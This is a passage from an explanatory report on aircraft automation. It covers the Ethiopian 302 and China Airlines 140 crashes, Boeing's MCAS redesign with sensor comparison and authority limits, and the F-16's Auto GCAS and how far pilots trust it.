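| 05:40:14 | The captain trims nose-up for 2 seconds | 2.3 units |
| 05:40:22 | MCAS trims nose-down for about 7 seconds | 0.4 units |
| 05:40:28 | The captain trims nose-up for 9 seconds | 2.3 units |
| 05:40:38 | The crew cuts the power to the trim motor, at 332 knots | 2.3 units |
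| 05:40:43 | MCAS commands more nose-down trim, but the motor has no power | 2.3 units |
| 05:41:49 | The first officer tries the trim wheel, at over 340 knots | No useful change |
| 05:43:11 | With the power back on, the crew trims nose-up twice, briefly | 2.3 units |
| 05:43:21 | MCAS trims nose-down for about 5 seconds | 1.0 unit |
| 05:43:44 | The recording ends, at about 500 knots | |

The captain's first correction recovered only 0.2 of the 2.5 units of trim that MCAS had removed. His second reversed all of the second MCAS activation but still left the stabilizer 2.3 units below the autopilot's last setting. At the rate the stabilizer was moving, he would have needed to hold the switch for about 11 more seconds to return it to that setting.

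The first officer asked twice whether to use the cutout switches, and the captain said yes. This was a quick and correct diagnosis for a pilot with 361 hours, made about 35 seconds after MCAS first acted. Using the switches also fixed the stabilizer in a position where both pilots had to pull to keep the aircraft climbing. The nose tended to rise when both pulled and fall when only one did. The force on the columns averaged 94 pounds (43 kg) over the next two and a half minutes, more than nine times the certification limit for a sustained pull.

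The engines were still at take-off thrust. The overspeed warning started at about 05:41:20, when the speed passed 340 knots, and continued until the end of the flight. The captain then asked whether the trim was working. The first officer said it was not and offered to try it by hand. About five seconds after a sound like the trim wheel handle folding out, he reported that manual trim was not working either.

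At 05:42:54 both pilots read out "left alpha vane", the label of the warning light for the vane's heater. They had found the broken sensor, but nothing about the light linked it to the trim. Ten seconds later the captain said that their pull was not enough, and then "Put them up". The microphones picked up a click like the cutout switches moving back. The flight recorder does not store the switches' positions, but it registers the pilots' electric trim inputs only when both switches are on. It registered two such inputs immediately after the click, so both switches were on by then.

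The crew tried the autopilot again at the same moment. It could not engage because it requires a force of less than 5 pounds on the column, and they were pulling with about 100. The aircraft was nearly level, about 6,200 feet above the airfield, when MCAS acted for the last time, about five seconds after the crew's last trim input. While MCAS was still trimming, the pull on the columns fell from 100 to 78 pounds, and the nose dropped by more than eight degrees in 3.5 seconds. The pilots pulled again, but the dive steepened to more than 40 degrees.

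On 13 March the FAA grounded the 737 MAX. It had compared satellite tracking data from the flight with the Lion Air recordings, and wreckage from the crash site showed that the aircraft had been in a configuration in which MCAS could operate.

### Why the trim wheel was too heavy

The horizontal stabilizer pivots near its rear edge, and a jackscrew moves its front edge up or down. To raise the nose with the trim wheel, a pilot has to lower the front edge against the force of the air. That force grows roughly with the square of the airspeed, so at 340 knots it was about 60% greater than at 267 knots, the aircraft's speed when MCAS first acted.

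The pilots' pull on the columns added to the load. Pulling tilts the elevator up, and the air then pushes the back of the tail down. This raises the aircraft's nose, but it also tends to tip the front edge of the stabilizer up, the opposite of what the first officer was trying to do. The further the stabilizer was out of position, the harder the pilots had to pull and the harder the wheel became to turn.

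The pilots could have made the trim wheel easier to turn in two ways. They could have slowed down, or they could have eased their pull on the column for a moment, turned the wheel while the load was off the tail, and pulled again. Easing the pull lets the nose drop, and few pilots would do that on purpose about 3,000 feet above the airfield with a column they can barely hold. Reducing thrust was much less risky, but they would have had to start early because an aircraft at that speed takes time to slow down.

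The autothrottle did not reduce thrust for the climb as it should have, because the left and right airspeed readings disagreed so much that the flight management computer stopped sending it valid commands. The crew got no explicit alert. Their displays continued to show "ARM" where "N1" should have appeared. In this state the pilots could have pulled the thrust levers back without resistance from the autothrottle, but they never did.

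The Ethiopian investigation accepted that turning the trim wheel by hand would have taken too much force and too much time. Pilots could stop MCAS with the cutout switches at any point, but this only helped a crew that had first trimmed most of the way back or was flying slowly enough to use the wheel. The Lion Air crew of 28 October had trimmed by hand all the way to Jakarta.

### The dispute over the crew

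The EAIB attributed the crash to repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, triggered by an incorrect angle-of-attack reading. It listed ten contributing factors, all concerning the aircraft's design or Boeing's assessments, training and advice. One was that Boeing had failed to answer safety questions from Ethiopian Airlines.

American and French investigators who had taken part agreed with EAIB about MCAS but objected that it had written too little about the crew. According to the NTSB, a crew that followed the existing procedures could have recovered the aircraft. It wanted the pilots' inadequate use of electric trim and thrust listed as a cause alongside MCAS, and the airline's failure to prepare them listed as a contributing factor. NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing these comments itself after EAIB left them out of its final report. *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ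 et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, a page by the French accident investigation bureau, BEA, names "inappropriate crew actions" along with the sensor damage and MCAS.

Much of the French argument concerns the 75 seconds before MCAS first acted. When the column starts to shake, the memorized procedure is to disconnect the autopilot and autothrottle and lower the nose. The captain lowered the nose, but he left the thrust alone and tried three times to engage the autopilot. Under the checklist for unreliable airspeed, the crew would also have disconnected the autothrottle and set a lower thrust by hand. If they had followed either procedure, the aircraft would probably have been slower when they needed the trim wheel.

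Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports EAIB's reply that a sufficiently unusual emergency can cause a "total loss of understanding", and that the shaking column and contradictory signals had badly impaired the pilots' teamwork. EAIB also said that the messages that should have led the crew to the airspeed checklist, IAS DISAGREE and ALT DISAGREE, never appeared. The recorder does not store these messages, but the French and American investigators pointed out that the conditions for both had been met and that tests had produced them. BEA thought the crew had probably not noticed them.

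The published transcript cannot settle this disagreement because, according to the NTSB, EAIB altered the version the whole team had prepared, omitting key statements about the crew's performance and adding commentary. The investigators also disagreed about the sensor. The NTSB thought an object had struck it, while EAIB pointed to electrical and flight control faults in the preceding months that a bird strike could not explain. The vane's heater lost power within seconds of the false reading, which would fit a vane that had broken off, since the heater is inside it.

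The captain's attempts to use the autopilot are easier to defend than the unchanged thrust. Boeing's training manual recommended automation to reduce workload in abnormal situations, and according to its November bulletin, the trim problem occurred only in manual flight. A pilot who remembered the bulletin but had never practised the failure could reasonably have thought the autopilot would protect him. This may also be why the crew tried it again when they restored the power, though nobody can know.

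The French and American investigators make a strong case that the aircraft was recoverable. The captain could have held the trim switch for longer before the cutout, and again after the power came back on, when two brief inputs gained only about 0.2 units. But this does not show that the pilots were adequately prepared. Ethiopian Airlines had distributed the new instructions through Logipad, an app for flight documents, and BEA noted that the airline could not tell whether its crews had read and understood them. Regulators had not required any training. The pilots remembered the cutout switches, but they also had to remember to trim first and watch their speed while several alerts distracted them. In 2019, the NTSB itself criticised Boeing for expecting this much of pilots without testing whether they could do it.

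By leaving out the crew's actions, the EAIB also missed the chance to make useful recommendations. The NTSB wanted it to examine how well airlines teach pilots that the trim wheel gets harder to turn as speed increases. That lesson applies to a runaway stabilizer from any cause, including on older 737s that have no MCAS.

When the MAX returned to service, its runaway stabilizer checklist dealt with both problems. Pilots now disengage the autopilot and autothrottle, control pitch and airspeed, and use the electric trim to reduce the force on the column before they move the cutout switches. The checklist also states that turning the trim wheel may take both pilots, and that slowing down makes it easier to turn.

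### China Airlines 140

An Airbus crew had fought an automatic trim system 25 years earlier. On 26 April 1994, China Airlines flight 140, an A300-600 with 271 people on board, was approaching Nagoya in Japan. At about 1,000 feet, the first officer, who was flying by hand, accidentally triggered go-around mode, which adds thrust and commands a climb. The captain noticed and told him to disengage it, but the mode stayed active. The crew then engaged the autopilot, perhaps hoping it would return them to the approach path, but in go-around mode it tried to climb.

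The first officer pushed the column forward to continue the descent. In this mode, pushing the column did not disconnect the autopilot. The autopilot held its climb command by moving the stabilizer the other way, from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up, close to the limit. For a while the elevator and the stabilizer nearly cancelled each other out, so the aircraft kept descending, but it was now badly out of trim. The aircraft had no warning to alert the crew directly to this.

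The crew disconnected the autopilot about half a minute after engaging it. Like the cutout switches on flight 302, this stopped the automatic trim but did not reverse it. Automatic stall protection then raised the thrust, which pushed the nose up further because the engines are below the wings. The captain took over and tried to go around. The nose rose to more than 50 degrees, the aircraft stalled, and 264 people died.

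These pilots knew they had an autopilot and could see its mode on their displays, so hidden automation was less of a problem than on the MAX. They apparently did not understand that pushing against the autopilot would make it trim in the opposite direction. Their manual warned against opposing the autopilot in this mode, but a pilot might well expect a hard push on the column to disconnect it, just as pressing the brake in a car normally cancels cruise control.

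Airbus had known about the danger from earlier incidents, including one at Moscow in 1991. In June 1993 it offered airlines a modification that disconnected the autopilot if a pilot pushed hard on the column in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus recommended the change but did not require it, and China Airlines planned to make it when the flight control computers next needed repair. Four months after the crash, the French aviation authority made the modification mandatory.

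## The redesigned MCAS: sensor comparison and limits on authority

The revised runaway stabilizer checklist helps pilots after the trim has gone wrong. During the grounding, Boeing also rewrote MCAS so that one bad sensor should no longer cause that problem. The FAA approved the changes in November 2020, after a review of more than 22 months.

Boeing kept MCAS because the 737 MAX does not meet US rules on column feel without it, and Boeing had not proposed another fix. In a genuine high-angle manoeuvre, the new version trims nose-down at the same rate as the original, by up to 2.5 degrees, and pulling on the column still does not interrupt it. Boeing changed what can start MCAS and how far it can move the stabilizer in total.

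### Comparing the two sensors

Each flight control computer now receives readings from both angle-of-attack sensors. Once the flaps are up, a function called the split vane monitor compares the two readings. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the computers switch off both MCAS and speed trim, the older function it belongs to, for the rest of the flight.

Boeing could not set the limit much closer to zero, because healthy sensors also disagree a little. Each has its own tolerances, and the air can briefly meet the two sides of the nose at different angles. A lower limit would switch MCAS off unnecessarily, and a higher one would let larger errors through. These are the results for four pairs of readings, assuming that any large difference lasts long enough:

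| Case | Left sensor | Right sensor | Difference | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two healthy sensors (invented) | 3° | 6° | 3° | MCAS stays on |
| The Lion Air error, at a true angle of 4° | 25° | 4° | 21° | MCAS switches off |
| Flight 302, with the right sensor at its highest reading | 74.5° | 15.3° | 59.2° | MCAS switches off |
| Two sensors frozen as on Lufthansa 1829 | 4.2° | 4.6° | 0.4° | MCAS stays on |

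The Lion Air result is the same at any true angle, because a constant 21-degree error always produces a 21-degree disagreement, almost four times the limit.

But the monitor needs time to react, and on flight 610 MCAS started as soon as the flaps were fully up. Another change covers that gap by letting MCAS activate only if the measured angle rises from below its threshold to above it while the flaps are already up and a pilot is flying by hand. On both accident flights the false reading was high well before both conditions were met, so it should not have started the new MCAS even without the sensor comparison.

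### Middle-value selection

If the two readings agree to within 5.5 degrees, the computer uses the median of the left reading, the right reading and its own previous output, which starts at zero. With readings of 3 and 6 degrees and a previous output of 4, the new output is 4.

This method is weaker than voting with three sensors, because the previous output is not a third measurement. But the output changes only when both readings are above it or both are below it. Suppose the true angle stays at 3 degrees and a faulty sensor swings between 1 and 7. An average of the two sensors would swing between 2 and 5 degrees, but the middle value stays at 3. The FAA says this is the purpose of the method, which deals with oscillations too small for the split vane monitor to catch. On Qantas 72, averaging let a spike from one sensor into the Airbus computers.

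If the aircraft really pitches up and the readings rise to 8 and 9 degrees, the output moves to 8. The output therefore follows the lower reading when the angle is increasing, so a sensor that reads 5 degrees too high cannot start MCAS on its own. When the angle is decreasing, the output follows the higher reading, so the same sensor could make MCAS reset later than it should.

### One activation and a limit on the total

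The original MCAS could act again five seconds after a pilot used the trim switches. In the new version, using the switches only pauses MCAS. When the pilot releases them, MCAS may resume if the angle of attack is still high and increasing, but it can only apply what remains of the original command. It can issue a new command only after the measured angle falls well below the threshold and then rises past it again.

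For example, suppose that the aircraft is flying slowly, so that the full command is 2.5 degrees:

| Event | Total nose-down trim by MCAS | Stabilizer compared with its starting position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MCAS trims nose-down until the pilot interrupts it | 1.5° | 1.5° nose-down |
| The pilot trims back 1° | 1.5° | 0.5° nose-down |
| The angle keeps increasing, and MCAS uses the rest of its command | 2.5° | 1.5° nose-down |
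| The angle falls, and MCAS takes out what it added after the pilot's input | MCAS resets | 0.5° nose-down |

The redesigned MCAS returns the stabilizer to where the pilot left it, not to where it was before the manoeuvre. With the original version, if the pilot only partly corrected the trim, the error would have grown with every activation.

Separate high-angle events could still add up, so the computers also record where the stabilizer was when MCAS first activated. If it moves too far from that position, they switch off MCAS and speed trim for the rest of the flight. Boeing chose the distance so that pilots, unlike the crew of flight 302, can always hold the aircraft level with the column alone, without using the trim or cutout switches.

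The recorded position resets after one minute on autopilot, or after five minutes of manual flight below the threshold. The FAA doesn't expect MCAS ever to reach this limit, given the other changes.

### Checking the computers

Comparing sensors does not help if a flight control computer processes correct data incorrectly. While reviewing the whole trim system, Boeing and the FAA found an extremely unlikely computer fault that could move the stabilizer, and pilots would have had to counter that movement in time. A failure inside a single integrated circuit might cause the fault.

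Boeing responded with the Cross-FCC Trim Monitor (FCC stands for flight control computer). One computer normally controls the trim while the other stands by. Both now calculate the trim command from the same data, and each compares its own result with the commands both computers actually send. If the other computer's commands are wrong for a total of one second, the computer that detects the error takes over and blocks them. Because both computers use the same data, the monitor can detect a faulty calculation but not a faulty sensor.

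More monitoring also creates more chances for false alarms. During Boeing's test flights of the new software, a light labelled STAB OUT OF TRIM came on because the two computers received slightly different input data, and Boeing had to revise the software again.

The review also found that stabilizer trim wires were too close together to meet a 2007 rule. A short circuit between them could have been hazardous, so Boeing rerouted the wiring in 12 places.

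### Not relying on a quick response

These changes reflect a major shift in what the FAA expected of pilots. After the Lion Air crash, the agency looked at the flight of 28 October, whose crew had landed safely, and concluded that "an average crew with no prior awareness could sort out the failure scenario" using existing procedures. One flight was weak evidence for that conclusion, especially since there was a third pilot in the cockpit.

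By 2020 the FAA required that after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safe flight be "not dependent on the timeliness of the flightcrew performing a non-normal procedure". A non-normal procedure is a checklist for something that has gone wrong, such as a runaway stabilizer. The FAA still wants pilots to use the checklist, but the aircraft should remain controllable if they are slow to start.

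If a sensor is faulty in the way Lion Air's was, the new software switches MCAS off without any action by the crew. If MCAS still activates falsely, the pilots should be able to hold the nose up while they work out what is wrong. The FAA concluded that no failure of the speed trim system now requires immediate action or exceptional skill. Boeing tested many of these failures in simulators, and Boeing and the FAA also included airline pilots with varied experience in the human factors evaluations.

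Congress also addressed pilots' reaction times in December 2020. Under a provision in *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, a manufacturer seeking approval for an airliner must show that its assumptions about how quickly pilots respond are realistic, based on tests, analysis or other technical validation. The provision applies once the FAA has issued the necessary regulations. It is less strict than the principle the FAA applied to the 737 MAX, because a design may still depend on a timely response if the manufacturer can justify the time it assumes.

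### The cost of having two sensors

When the two sensors disagree, the split vane monitor cannot determine which is right, so the aircraft loses MCAS and speed trim for the rest of the flight, even though one sensor may be working correctly.

In effect, Boeing accepted more missed interventions in exchange for fewer false ones. This is an easy choice for MCAS because the system matters only in conditions that airline flights rarely reach, and the FAA found that the aircraft's basic stall behaviour met the rules with or without it. Switching off would be much harder to accept for a function the aircraft needed all the time.

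The pilots get a general caution light, a flight control light and a SPEED TRIM FAIL light on the overhead panel. The SPEED TRIM FAIL light stays on until the end of the flight and requires no action from the crew. That is appropriate for a failure that leaves the aircraft flyable, but the label doesn't refer to MCAS or the sensors. The AOA DISAGREE message has a higher threshold of 10 degrees, so at a difference of 7 degrees, pilots would learn that speed trim had failed but not why.

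### When MCAS still runs on one sensor

MCAS stays on after some sensor failures. If the aircraft detects an electrical fault in one sensor, the computers run MCAS on the other sensor alone, without the split vane monitor or middle-value selection.

The Lion Air aircraft had both a detectable and an undetectable sensor fault within a few days. With the new software, MCAS would have kept working from the healthy right sensor after the original left one failed, and would have switched off once the engineer fitted the faulty replacement.

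According to the FAA, this design keeps MCAS and speed trim available after a single detected failure, and a second, independent failure on the same flight is extremely improbable. That is reasonable as long as the failures are independent, but the frozen Airbus sensors show that they may not be. If the remaining sensor did trigger MCAS wrongly, the consequences would be less serious than before, because MCAS would issue only one command of at most 2.5 degrees. The pilots would still have to pull hard to counter it.

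The SPEED TRIM FAIL light is confusing for the crew because it can mean either that MCAS is off or that MCAS is running on one sensor. In the second case, the light comes on when the pilots check for stored cautions before descent, although speed trim and MCAS are still working.

### The demand for a third source

The 2020 changes stop a bad angle-of-attack sensor from repeatedly trimming the nose down, but the sensor can still trigger the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and corrupt the speed and altitude displays. Canadian and European regulators demanded further changes, which led Boeing to add another source of angle-of-attack data and a switch for silencing the stick shaker.

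The additions became law through a separate dispute over a deadline for alerting systems. In 2020 Congress had barred the FAA from certifying an airliner after 27 December 2022 unless its alerting system helped pilots decide which problem to deal with first. The NTSB had recommended much the same in 2019. Two new versions of the 737 MAX, the MAX 7 and the larger MAX 10, still had the older alerting system and were going to miss the deadline.

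Some aviation unions warned that keeping the deadline could threaten the new aircraft and lead to job losses, according to Claims Journal (2022). Families of people killed in the two crashes opposed lifting the deadline, as did Chesley "Sully" Sullenberger, the pilot who landed an airliner on the Hudson River, and Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House transportation committee.

Congress exempted aircraft from the alerting requirement if their manufacturers had applied for approval before 27 December 2020, which covered both new versions. In return, at the urging of Senator Maria Cantwell, it required a "synthetic enhanced angle-of-attack system" and a way to shut off stall and overspeed warnings on every 737 MAX. Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX* notes that many people already considered these upgrades inevitable. If so, Congress gave up the alerting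 requirement partly in return for changes that were coming anyway, although the law added deadlines and made Boeing pay for the upgrades.

A better alerting system would help pilots prioritise after many kinds of failure, while the enhanced angle-of-attack system is meant to stop one kind of failure from setting off so many alerts. The enhanced system would probably have helped the crews of flights 610 and 302 more, but it does nothing for a crew whose confusing alerts come from another fault.

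### How the enhanced system works

Boeing did not add a third vane. An engineer quoted by AirInsight described "a virtual third source", a value that the aircraft's computers synthesise and compare with readings from the two real sensors. If the computers derive this value from other kinds of measurement, it could have an advantage over a third vane because it would still work if the vanes froze.

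Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes the system as five plausibility checks and gives three examples. As the nose rises for take-off, a vane should briefly swing to a high angle. Once the aircraft has gained speed, the vane should read near zero. A vane hit by a bird may jump to a very high angle and lose its heater current. When a reading fails a check, the software blocks it or substitutes a default value before other systems can use it. The pilots then see AOA FAIL and whether the faulty vane is on the left or right.

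This addresses the main weakness of the 2020 design, since the aircraft can now identify which sensor is wrong. The checks also match the sensor failures in both accidents. A sensor with Lion Air's constant error would not settle near zero after take-off, and the left sensor on flight 302 failed in the way the bird-strike check is designed to detect.

Boeing's engineers searched several million 737 flight records for sensor failures and say the new checks would have caught every one. This is encouraging, but the engineers designed the checks with known failures in mind, so a new type of failure would be a harder test. The result also does not show how often the checks would reject a healthy sensor.

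The new switch is for cases the checks miss. Canada's regulator required it because the stick shaker's noise and vibration make it harder for a pilot to keep flying safely. Pulling the switch stops the warning without changing how the aircraft flies. It could also stop a genuine stall warning, so pilots must first be sure that the warning is false. The crew of the 28 October flight, whose column shook until landing, would have had plenty of time to decide that.

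### Status in late 2026

The FAA (2026) certified the MAX 7 on 3 August and the MAX 10 on 20 October. Congress had tied two deadlines to the second approval. From October 2027, every newly built 737 MAX must have the enhanced system and the switch before entering service, and aircraft already flying must have them by October 2029, according to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*. Boeing intends to make the system standard in production and offer a retrofit for older aircraft. Airlines will receive instructions for installing the hardware, including a new panel, according to the FAA's *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*.

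Canadian and European regulators were still reviewing the MAX 10 in early December. *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10* (Johnsson and Slutsken, 2026) reports that Transport Canada expected to finish in early 2027. Until the retrofit deadline, airlines may keep flying older 737 MAX aircraft on which a faulty vane disables MCAS but can still shake the control column and cause false readings on the pilots' displays.

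## The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) does nothing if its data are doubtful, just as the redesigned MCAS switches off when its two sensors disagree. This is more surprising in Auto GCAS, whose only purpose is to stop aircraft from hitting the ground. Its developers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and staying out of the pilot's way.

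*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an early success of the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS). In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The turn became a dive, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit warning sounded "altitude" and then "pull up" while his instructor shouted over the radio from another jet, but the pilot could not respond. Auto GCAS then rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

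Crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground account for 26% of F-16 losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to US Air Force statistics quoted in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The pilot may be unconscious, or may have lost track of which way is up. Earlier systems only gave warnings. According to *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015), warnings were not enough because they were prone to false alarms, an incapacitated pilot cannot act on them, and a conscious pilot may misread them or fly the wrong escape maneuver. Lockheed Martin, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and NASA therefore developed a system that takes control.

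### Do no harm, do not impede, avoid collision

Auto GCAS could itself crash the aircraft if, for instance, the navigation system failed and gave a wrong attitude, causing Auto GCAS to roll the fighter upside down and pull it into the ground. Under the first requirement, "do no harm", monitors check the subsystems that Auto GCAS relies on, and it is not allowed to start a recovery while any of them has a fault. Auto GCAS becomes available again when the fault clears, whereas the new MCAS stays off for the rest of the flight.

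Under the same requirement, Auto GCAS blocks a recovery during aerial refuelling, when a sudden pull-up could presumably send the aircraft into the tanker, and when the angle of attack is too high or the aircraft is too slow. It alerts the pilot if speed is the reason. The developers also put the pilot's ability to interrupt a recovery under "do no harm", so they treated it as a safety feature.

Under "do not impede", Auto GCAS must not activate during landings, its terrain map must be accurate enough to avoid unnecessary recoveries, and pilots must be able to switch the system off. "Avoid collision" comes only after this, and specifies when to start the recovery, how to fly it, and that it must end as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain.

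This order means that the system sometimes fails to intervene when it is needed. For example, it doesn't help an unconscious pilot whose navigation system has also failed. *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an introduction by the FAA VAIL Project, a group building open-source versions, defends the order by arguing that pilots will turn off a system that keeps interfering, and then it can't protect them. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot told researchers a single false recovery would probably be enough to get the system turned off.

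Suppose, using invented numbers, that one system can prevent 98% of ground collisions but annoys pilots so much that they keep it on for only half of their flying. If the underlying risk is the same in both halves, it prevents 49% of collisions. A system that intervenes less readily and can prevent only 80%, but is always on, prevents many more.

### Waiting until 1.5 seconds remain

Auto GCAS repeatedly calculates the recovery it would fly if it took over at that moment, and compares that path with a stored map of terrain heights. The "time available" is how much longer it could wait before the recovery path would just touch the ground. According to Koltai, Ho and colleagues in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, the system acts when 1.5 seconds remain. It rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity.

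A rough calculation shows what this means for an aircraft diving towards flat ground with its wings already level. The pull-up costs *v*²(1 − cos *γ*)/*a* of height, where *v* is the speed, *γ* is the dive angle and *a* is the acceleration that bends the path upwards. At 5 g, *a* is about 40 m/s², because gravity cancels roughly one of the five. The 1.5 seconds before the pull-up cost another 1.5*v* sin *γ*. At 200 m/s (about 390 knots), ignoring safety buffers and the time needed to build up to 5 g, the results are:

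| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull-up | Height lost in the 1.5 seconds before it | Height at which Auto GCAS acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5° | 4 m | 26 m | 30 m |
| 30° | 134 m | 150 m | 284 m |
| 60° | 500 m | 260 m | 760 m |

No fixed trigger height would work for all three dives. A trigger at 300 metres would interrupt the pilot in the 5° dive with about 17 seconds to spare, but in the 60° dive it would be 200 metres too low. Earlier developers had nevertheless used distance from the ground to judge what pilots would find a nuisance. FlightGlobal describes a US-Swedish version in which the pilot chose a minimum height above the terrain for each mission.

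The 1.5-second figure came from a 1995 study in which pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started an aggressive recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. After each run they rated their timing and anxiety, which helped show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than intended. The developers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it started with less than 1.5 seconds available, because an alert pilot would already have acted. Lyons and colleagues call this interval the "nuisance budget".

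Waiting reduces false interventions because it provides evidence about the pilot. With ten seconds left, a pilot diving towards a hillside could be making an attack run or could be unconscious, and the flight path alone may not show which. With 1.5 seconds left, a pilot who has not pulled up is probably in trouble. Acting later usually means missing more real dangers, but Auto GCAS loses little by waiting. The ground does not move and the recovery is always the same manoeuvre, so the software can calculate the last safe moment fairly precisely.

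The recovery also has to be aggressive. A 2 g pull-up from the 30° dive would take more than 500 metres of altitude instead of 134, so the system would have to act much earlier, when many pilots would still be in control.

Auto GCAS has two settings. The "norm" setting has safety buffers that are adequate for most flying but could cause false recoveries when a pilot deliberately flies low. The "min" setting has smaller buffers for low-level flight, which give less protection.

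Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the developers flew 103 test flights of the system on a two-seat F-16 before AFRL passed its work to the fighter programme offices in 2010. Another report in the magazine gives 141 flight hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries for tests that ended over Death Valley and the Sierra Nevada.

### What the pilot sees and can do

Pilots can see a recovery coming. Two arrowheads, called chevrons, appear at the left and right of the head-up display, which projects information into the pilot's forward view. They move toward each other as the danger grows and meet when 1.5 seconds remain. Auto GCAS also notifies the pilot when a recovery starts and when it ends.

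A pilot can interrupt a recovery, start one manually, change the protection setting or turn the system off. Auto GCAS can presumably act again if the aircraft heads back towards the ground, but unlike repeated MCAS activations, repeated recoveries do not leave the pilot with a growing error to correct.

Pilots learn about Auto GCAS in training before they use it in operations. They also recognise its manoeuvre, because they would roll level and pull up themselves to avoid the ground. In 2018, 737 MAX pilots had not been taught about MCAS, and its actions did not match what they would have done themselves.

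The test pilots disagreed about whether the chevrons should be on by default. Supporters said they gave pilots a chance to recover before the system did. Opponents worried that pilots would use them as a gauge of how low they could fly. Koltai and colleagues found that pilots who test aircraft during development typically wanted the chevrons off by default, while those who test aircraft for operational use wanted them on.

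### Studies of pilots' trust

Air University's *Performance wing team researches human machine trust* quotes Joseph Lyons of AFRL as saying that pilots "initially … did not really like" a system that takes full control of their aircraft. His group interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at length before the system had much of an operational record. The pilots said they trusted it mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also mentioned its reliability, the chevrons and the familiar manoeuvre.

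Eleven of the 15 drew how their trust had changed relative to what they thought the system could do. Most of these eleven trusted it too little at first and ended up trusting it only slightly less than its abilities justified. Most of the 15 also said they would accept automation that does the whole job and then informs the human, which is surprising given that their training emphasises self-reliance.

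Their answers also revealed two risks. Some said Auto GCAS would be good for their colleagues but that they did not need it themselves, which could lead pilots to switch it off. Three said it would change how they flew, and one pilot reported already being more comfortable flying lower. If many pilots fly closer to the ground because they have the system, it will prevent fewer deaths than its designers expect.

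These studies are weak evidence about ordinary squadron pilots. The participants had worked with Auto GCAS for a median of 2.5 years, and Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that people who help test a system may be biased in its favour. Interviews also cannot show which feature caused the trust. Later work by Lyons's group also included fighter pilots, and Hobbs and colleagues cite it as finding that being able to turn the system off was an important reason for trusting it.

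### The record since 2014

The Air Force introduced Auto GCAS on newer F-16s in September 2014. Its first credited save was in Syria, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. AFRL's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since then. Counting a save means judging that the pilot would not have recovered in time, which is easy for the unconscious student in Arizona but may be harder in other cases.

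AFRL also states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of the F-16 crashes in which pilots fly into the ground. Lyons and colleagues describe this as a design figure based on past accidents, so it is not a success rate measured in service. Neither this figure nor the count of saved pilots measures how often the system pulls up unnecessarily, which would be the best test of the "do not impede" requirement.

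The FAA VAIL Project claims that the F-16 has had no accidents of this type in the more than eight years since it received Auto GCAS. This deserves some caution because the project cites no accident data, and the claim can only hold for aircraft that have the system. In 2001, a test pilot and a photographer died in an F-16 without it. Air Force Reserve Command reports that the commander of the squadron that tested Auto GCAS later said it could have saved them.

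Many older F-16s have analogue flight controls, which make installation difficult. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* covers the loss of one such aircraft on a night mission on 6 January 2026. The pilot reported that a computer malfunction prevented him from seeing his flight path or altitude, then said he was ejecting. Taiwan asked the United States to speed up installation of Auto GCAS, which, according to local reports, was not expected to be complete until 2028. Auto GCAS might have helped a pilot who couldn't tell how high he was. But if the same malfunction had affected data it needs, under "do no harm" it would have stayed off.

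The system also does not prevent crashes from most other causes. For example, Cohen (2024), in *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea*, reports that an F-16 crashed in a field after partially losing power.

Despite these limits, the technology moved to the F-35 in 2019, according to AFRL. The US Navy also plans to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

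### Why airliners and cars are harder

A fighter can climb steeply enough that one escape manoeuvre works almost anywhere. Slower aircraft with less power may not be able to climb over the terrain ahead, so their systems must choose among at least three escape routes: straight ahead, left and right. Gentler manoeuvres must also start earlier. NLR's *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)* nevertheless reports that engineers see no reason why airliners could not have similar technology.

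The comparison is even weaker for MCAS and the Airbus protections, which respond to the angle of attack. Auto GCAS can use terrain heights stored in advance, but those systems depend on sensors at the moment of danger, and the readings may be much the same whether a pilot is pulling back against a false intervention or is about to stall.

Cars face moving hazards that no map can show, and their drivers have usually had no training on the automatic system. A false recovery in an F-16 normally takes it away from the ground for a few seconds, but false braking can put a car in the path of the vehicle behind. Waiting to intervene is also riskier in a car. An alert driver can often still steer around an obstacle after it is too late to stop, so by the time it is clear that the driver will not react, braking may only reduce the force of the collision.

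## Phantom braking in cars and trucks

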